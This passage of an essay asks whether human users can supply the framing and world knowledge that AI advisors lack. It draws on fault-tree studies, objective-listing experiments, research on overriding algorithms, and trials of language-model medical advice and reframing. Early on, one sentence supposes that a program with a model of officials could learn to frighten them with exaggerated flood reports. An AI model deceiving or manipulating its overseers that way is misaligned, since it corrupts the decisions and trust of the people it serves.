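A machine may not need general knowledge of the world if the person using it has that knowledge. People can choose the options and factors, and the machine then works only with those. The road authority's engineers would decide that floods, traffic and ambulances matter and put a number on each, and a program would do the arithmetic. McCarthy thought MYCIN worked roughly this way and could do a fair job with no common sense of its own, "provided the user has common sense" and knows what the program can't do.

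A user can meet the first of these conditions but not the second. Any doctor knows that a cholera patient is losing fluid, but she may assume that a program with an entry for the cholera bacterium already accounts for this. McCarthy did not seem very worried. He suspected that people doubted doctors could understand MYCIN's limits partly because programmers always come to think their users are idiots.

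Defenders of human-supplied framing can accept that good advice requires a general world model. They deny only that the machine has to contain it, so step 5 would be true of the engineers and the program together but false of the program alone. Leaving the world model out of the program would also make it safer, because a program with no model of officials cannot learn to frighten them with exaggerated flood reports.

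The drawback is that the program also lacks whatever the engineers leave out. Psychologists have measured how much people leave out, even when they know the subject well.

### What people leave out

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used one for a car that won't start, and *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the details. The full tree had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine and mischief, plus one for "all other problems". College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Some of them saw a tree with three branches missing. If they had noticed the gap, they would have assigned the failures from those branches to "all other problems". The researchers later repeated the test with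 professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Group | Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share if they had fully allowed for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | |
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

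Students with the full tree attributed 39 of every 100 failures to the starting system, ignition and mischief. When those branches were missing, the number attributed to "all other problems" rose by only 6, about a sixth of the missing failures. The mechanics allowed for about two-fifths. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students, which seems a little harsh, though the groups were too small for a precise comparison. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased than people who knew less, but still didn't allow fully for missing branches.

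Ignorance can't explain the mechanics' result, since every mechanic knows that cars have ignition systems. The instructions even included a warning that the listed categories probably didn't cover every possibility. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures less likely overall. Similarly, an engineer who checks a short list of hazards may come to think the repair itself is safer.

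Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people underestimate the causes a fault tree leaves out. People may not think of the missing causes (availability). They may assign a missing cause to a remaining branch, for example by blaming the battery for a faulty starter (ambiguity). Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). If trust is part of the explanation, a professional-looking program could make its users less likely to notice what it omits.

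In these experiments, people checked a frame that somebody else had drawn up. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) instead had business students list from scratch all the objectives that mattered to them in choosing a business school or a summer internship. The students then ticked the relevant items on a master list of about 30 objectives and marked the ones that matched something they had already written.

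In the first study, 62 students had written down an average of 6.0 of the objectives they later ticked on a master list, and recognised another 7.6 only when they saw the list. For 70 executive students, the averages were 6.6 and 7.7. In the third study, 28 students who were looking for an internship had a week to think, with a reminder halfway through. They wrote down an average of 6.8 objectives and still missed 7.9.

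Many of the missed objectives were important. The internship students later rated them 6.8 out of 9 on average, compared with 7.4 for the ones they had thought of themselves. They gave only 2.9 to a bogus objective about mentoring other employees, so they weren't approving of everything they saw. Among the executive students, 35% had not written down the objective they ranked first a week later.

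This doesn't show that people miss half of what is relevant to their decisions. A student might forget that an internship should improve her CV but remember to look for a well-known company, and so choose the same internship she would have chosen anyway. Bond and colleagues did not test whether the extra objectives changed anyone's choice. But objectives should be the easiest part of a frame for people to supply, because they are about what people themselves want.

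People may find it harder to supply facts about the world. Slovic and colleagues quote the geographer Robert Kates, who studied people living on flood plains and blamed their poor preparation on an "inability of individuals to conceptualize floods that have never occurred". Flood plain managers seemed to treat recent floods as the upper limit of what they needed to worry about. If the road authority's engineers have never seen the detour flood, they may leave floods out, even though they all know that rivers flood.

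Experts also miss connections between parts of a system. The Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had five emergency cooling systems, but their control cables ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five. Slovic and colleagues chose this case because something went wrong, so we can't infer from it how often experts make such mistakes. But it shows that a team with specialists in every part of a plant can still miss a danger that affects several parts at once.

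### Overruling the machine

People can also supply a missing consideration afterwards, by rejecting a recommendation that ignores something they know. For example, if a table predicts that Professor Glotz will go to the cinema, anyone who hears that he has a broken leg should overrule the prediction.

The record of people who overrule algorithms at work is mostly poor. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers could overrule the test, and those who appeared to do so more often made worse hires on average, measured by how long the workers stayed.

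Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), they found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of information it lacked and reacted less to dramatic events.

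A case from child protection is more encouraging. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied a hotline whose software had displayed some incorrect risk scores because of a technical fault. The staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They had other information about the families, which seems to have helped them notice some of the errors.

It is hard to improve on a good algorithm by overruling it. If its recommendation between two options is right 90% of the time, someone who overrules it at random will be right only 10% of the time. To improve overall accuracy, she has to be right in more than half of the cases where she overrules it. The observer who watched Glotz was right in 12 of the 30 cases where she overruled the table, so she made its record worse.

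She doesn't need such a high success rate if following a bad recommendation does more harm than wrongly rejecting a good one. Suppose it does r times as much harm. Overruling then reduces the total harm if the share of correct overrides is greater than

1 / (1 + r)

The share must exceed a half when r is 1, but only a tenth when r is 9, so at that ratio even random overrides of the 90% algorithm would do as much good as harm. For a doctor who gives fluids as well as the tetracycline MYCIN recommends, r is far higher than 9, because unnecessary fluids do little harm and untreated cholera kills. We can learn little about cases like hers from the hiring and bail studies, because they concern common decisions between two options, with no opportunity for anyone to suggest a third.

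### What patients tell a language model

A person who consults a language model usually knows about fewer subjects than the model does, but she still supplies much of the frame, because the model has to work from what she chooses to mention.

Bean and colleagues tested this arrangement in a randomised trial with 1,298 members of the public and ten medical scenarios. Participants read a scenario, named the conditions that might explain it, and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) reports that the participants with language models were no better than the control group at choosing what to do and worse at identifying relevant conditions.

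The models were very good at that second task on their own. When Bean and colleagues gave them the full text of the scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%.

The conversations allow a rough estimate of how much of this gap came from what users left out. GPT-4o mentioned at least one relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, so about 29 of the 60 points were lost because the model never mentioned a right answer. About 31 were lost because users received a right answer but did not include it in their own answers. The estimate is rough because it compares one model's conversations with an average for all three models.

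Users' omissions explain only part of the first loss. Users gave incomplete information at the start of about half of 30 sampled conversations, though some added more later. But the models also misinterpreted details users gave them, and they gave opposite advice to two people who described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. Omissions before the first right answer therefore probably account for less than half of the total gap. They may also have contributed to the later loss, since a model with an incomplete description is likely to suggest several wrong conditions alongside the right one and leave the user to choose.

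Researchers could settle the matter by adding the missing symptoms to the users' messages in the same conversations and running the models again. The improvement in the models' suggestions would show how much of the first loss came from omissions. To measure the effect on final decisions, they would need new participants to read the new answers.

These decisions were simulated, and real patients would probably take more care. But the participants had a big advantage over real patients, since somebody had already written down the important symptoms for them, and many still didn't pass them all on.

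Giving users more medical knowledge may not be enough to close the gap. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians diagnosed cases with or without a language model, and those with the model did not reason significantly better than those using the usual reference works. Physicians scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than physicians without it. Evidently, people working with a capable advisor can fail to benefit from much of its knowledge.

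### Misses that people and machines share

Two imperfect advisors are still better than one if they overlook different things. Suppose an engineer misses half of the considerations that would change the best option. If his program only calculates within the frame he gives it, the final decision leaves out all of these, or 50% of the total. If an advisor catches 80% of what he misses and he acts on every warning, the loss falls to

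0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.10

or 10%. But if the advisor catches only half of what he misses, because both tend to overlook the same things, the loss is

0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25

or 25%.

Testing the advisors alone could easily hide this difference. Suppose the engineer would notice half of all decisive considerations himself. The first advisor catches 80% of those he would notice and 80% of those he would miss. The second catches everything he would notice and half of what he would miss, or 75% in total. The two scores are similar, but the engineer loses two and a half times as much with the second advisor, because together they miss 25% of the considerations instead of 10%.

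The engineer may also ignore good warnings. If he acts on only half of them, even the first advisor leaves a loss of

0.5 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.30

or 30%. That is worse than the second advisor's result with an attentive engineer. In the medical trial, correct final answers were only about half as common as conversations in which GPT-4o had mentioned a relevant condition, so a figure of one half is not especially pessimistic.

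People and language models probably miss some of the same things, because models learn from what people write. But the car wash tests suggest that they also miss different things, since models often forgot that the car has to be at the car wash and people hardly ever did. An engineer would correct that kind of error at once. The errors that matter here are the ones people make, so testers need to record what people miss when they work alone and then count how much of it the advisor catches.

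### Prompts and checklists

The easiest way to widen people's frame is to tell them it is too narrow. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, asked 295 business students to list their objectives for an internship. The students listed 6.4 on average, and each then received one of six requests to look again. Five of the requests began by warning that people typically list less than half of their important objectives at the first attempt.

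| Request | Average number of objectives added |
|---|---|
| Review your list and add anything you missed | 0.55 |
| Warning, then add any more | 2.77 |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 |
| Warning, then add any more, using four categories | 3.56 |

Only 20% of the students who received the plain request added anything. The warning raised this to 88%. Students told to add nine more objectives wrote the longest lists, although most added far fewer than nine. On average, students rated the added objectives 7.2 out of 9, almost exactly as high as the objectives on their original lists.

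Bond and colleagues note that such a challenge requires "virtually no specific decision knowledge". A program could print the same challenge before every decision, so this is good evidence that a machine can improve a frame without a general world model. But the challenge works by helping people recall or work out what they want. If none of the engineers knows that the detour floods, asking them for nine more considerations won't reveal it.

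A checklist can supply facts that the user doesn't know, because the people who wrote it put their knowledge into it. The machine that displays it needs no knowledge of the world. The master lists in these studies were checklists of this kind, and they roughly doubled the number of objectives that people recognised as their own. They worked well partly because many people have chosen a business school before. Bond and colleagues think most individual decisions are unlikely to have a master list, so checklists are least available for the unusual decisions where the argument about advice is strongest.

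Giving people a few suggestions may be worse than giving them none. In another study by Bond and colleagues, some students saw four sample objectives, such as the school's ranking and the reputation of its faculty, before they wrote their own. After adjusting for the samples, the researchers found that these students did not list significantly more objectives than unaided students. When they then saw the master list, they identified an average of 10.8 relevant objectives they had missed, compared with 7.9 for the unaided students. The samples may have kept their attention on similar objectives. The researchers therefore recommend that people write their own list before consulting a template. An AI advisor could do the same by asking for the user's considerations before offering any of its own.

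Prompts can also cause false alarms. Slovic and colleagues point out that discussing an unlikely hazard makes it easier to imagine, so it seems more likely whatever the evidence. In the 1970s, some recombinant DNA researchers publicly raised remote dangers of their own work, and soon regretted it when people in the public debate treated those dangers as real. A road authority in flat country might similarly pay for protection against landslides because they were on a checklist.

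### Advisors that ask questions

A patient may know that her headache came on within seconds without realizing that this matters, but her doctor knows to ask how quickly it started. An advisor that asks questions can combine its knowledge of what is relevant with the user's knowledge of the case.

How much knowledge a program needs depends on the questions it asks. MYCIN asked about factors its designers had chosen, so it needed no knowledge beyond infections. A program could also ask "What might close the detour?" before every bridge repair. Here again the engineer has to think of floods, but if he or she does, and also supplies their probability and cost, the program can work out its advice.

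Someone who has never thought about flooding can easily answer "Does the detour run beside a river?", but the advisor has to know why rivers matter to roads in order to ask it. By the value of information standard, a question is worth asking if its answer could change the recommendation. An answer about the river could change it from full closure to half closure, whereas an answer about the colour of the bridge could not. To work this out, the advisor needs at least a rough model of what floods do.

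The advisor could instead ask about everything. If 200 hazards might close a road somewhere, and each question takes a minute, the engineer would spend more than three hours answering. An advisor with broad knowledge could pick the ten most likely hazards from a description of the area and ask about those in ten minutes. The engineer's answers would probably be better too, since few people would still be paying attention by question 150.

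Current language models have enough knowledge to ask such questions, but they don't always use it. In the medical trial, a model that received a partial description could have asked for the missing symptoms before suggesting a condition. The in-car assistants in CAR-bench had the same weakness.

### Advisors that propose new frames

To designers, reframing means changing what a problem is about. In a well-known example, office workers complain that the lifts are too slow, but making them faster would be unsafe. Someone realises that the real problem is boredom, so the owners improve the waiting area instead. Forethought wanted an assistant to do something similar when advising the head of an AI company, who had described his choice too narrowly.

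A machine that proposes new frames needs more world knowledge than one that prompts or asks. A question about the speed of lifts gives no sign that boredom is relevant, so the machine has to know how people feel about waiting and what would make it less boring, and then see that making the wait more pleasant is another way to deal with the complaints. A machine that can do this has most of the general world model that human-supplied framing was meant to make unnecessary, although people still choose which frame to use.

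Shin, Polyanskaya and colleagues (2025), in *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing*, tested whether this kind of help works. They gave each of 280 people with design experience one of three everyday problems, such as how a growing office can keep up its tradition of eating lunch together when nobody can agree where to go. Some worked alone. The others chatted freely with OpenAI's GPT-4o, asked it to generate new frames, or had it take them through a nine-step reframing method. Fifteen designers with a good understanding of reframing then rated the results without knowing how anyone had produced them.

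The frames produced with GPT-4o were not significantly more novel or useful than the others, however the designers used it. Of the 218 designers who used it, 93 said they had trouble building on its ideas, most often because the ideas weren't new. One designer complained that GPT-4o didn't understand why the lunches mattered to people.

The experiment was large enough to detect a medium-sized benefit but could have missed a small one. Most designers spent less than half an hour on the task. The experiment also tested only one model, from 2024, and newer models might do better.

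Shin and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4o widened the gap between experienced and inexperienced designers. Among designers who used it, those who understood reframing well produced frames about 13% more novel than the others did. But only 62 designers worked without GPT-4o, too few to show reliably whether the gap was smaller without it. If the conclusion is right, advisors that propose frames will help inexperienced people least, even though they need the help most.

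The raters judged novelty and usefulness, and neither is quite what the road authority needs. An expert in creative design might give "the detour might flood" a low score because it isn't novel. A more relevant test would use problems in which a fact outside the stated frame changes the best option, and count how many people find that fact with and without the model. It should also include control versions, as CORE-100 does, to count how often the model leads people to change a good decision.
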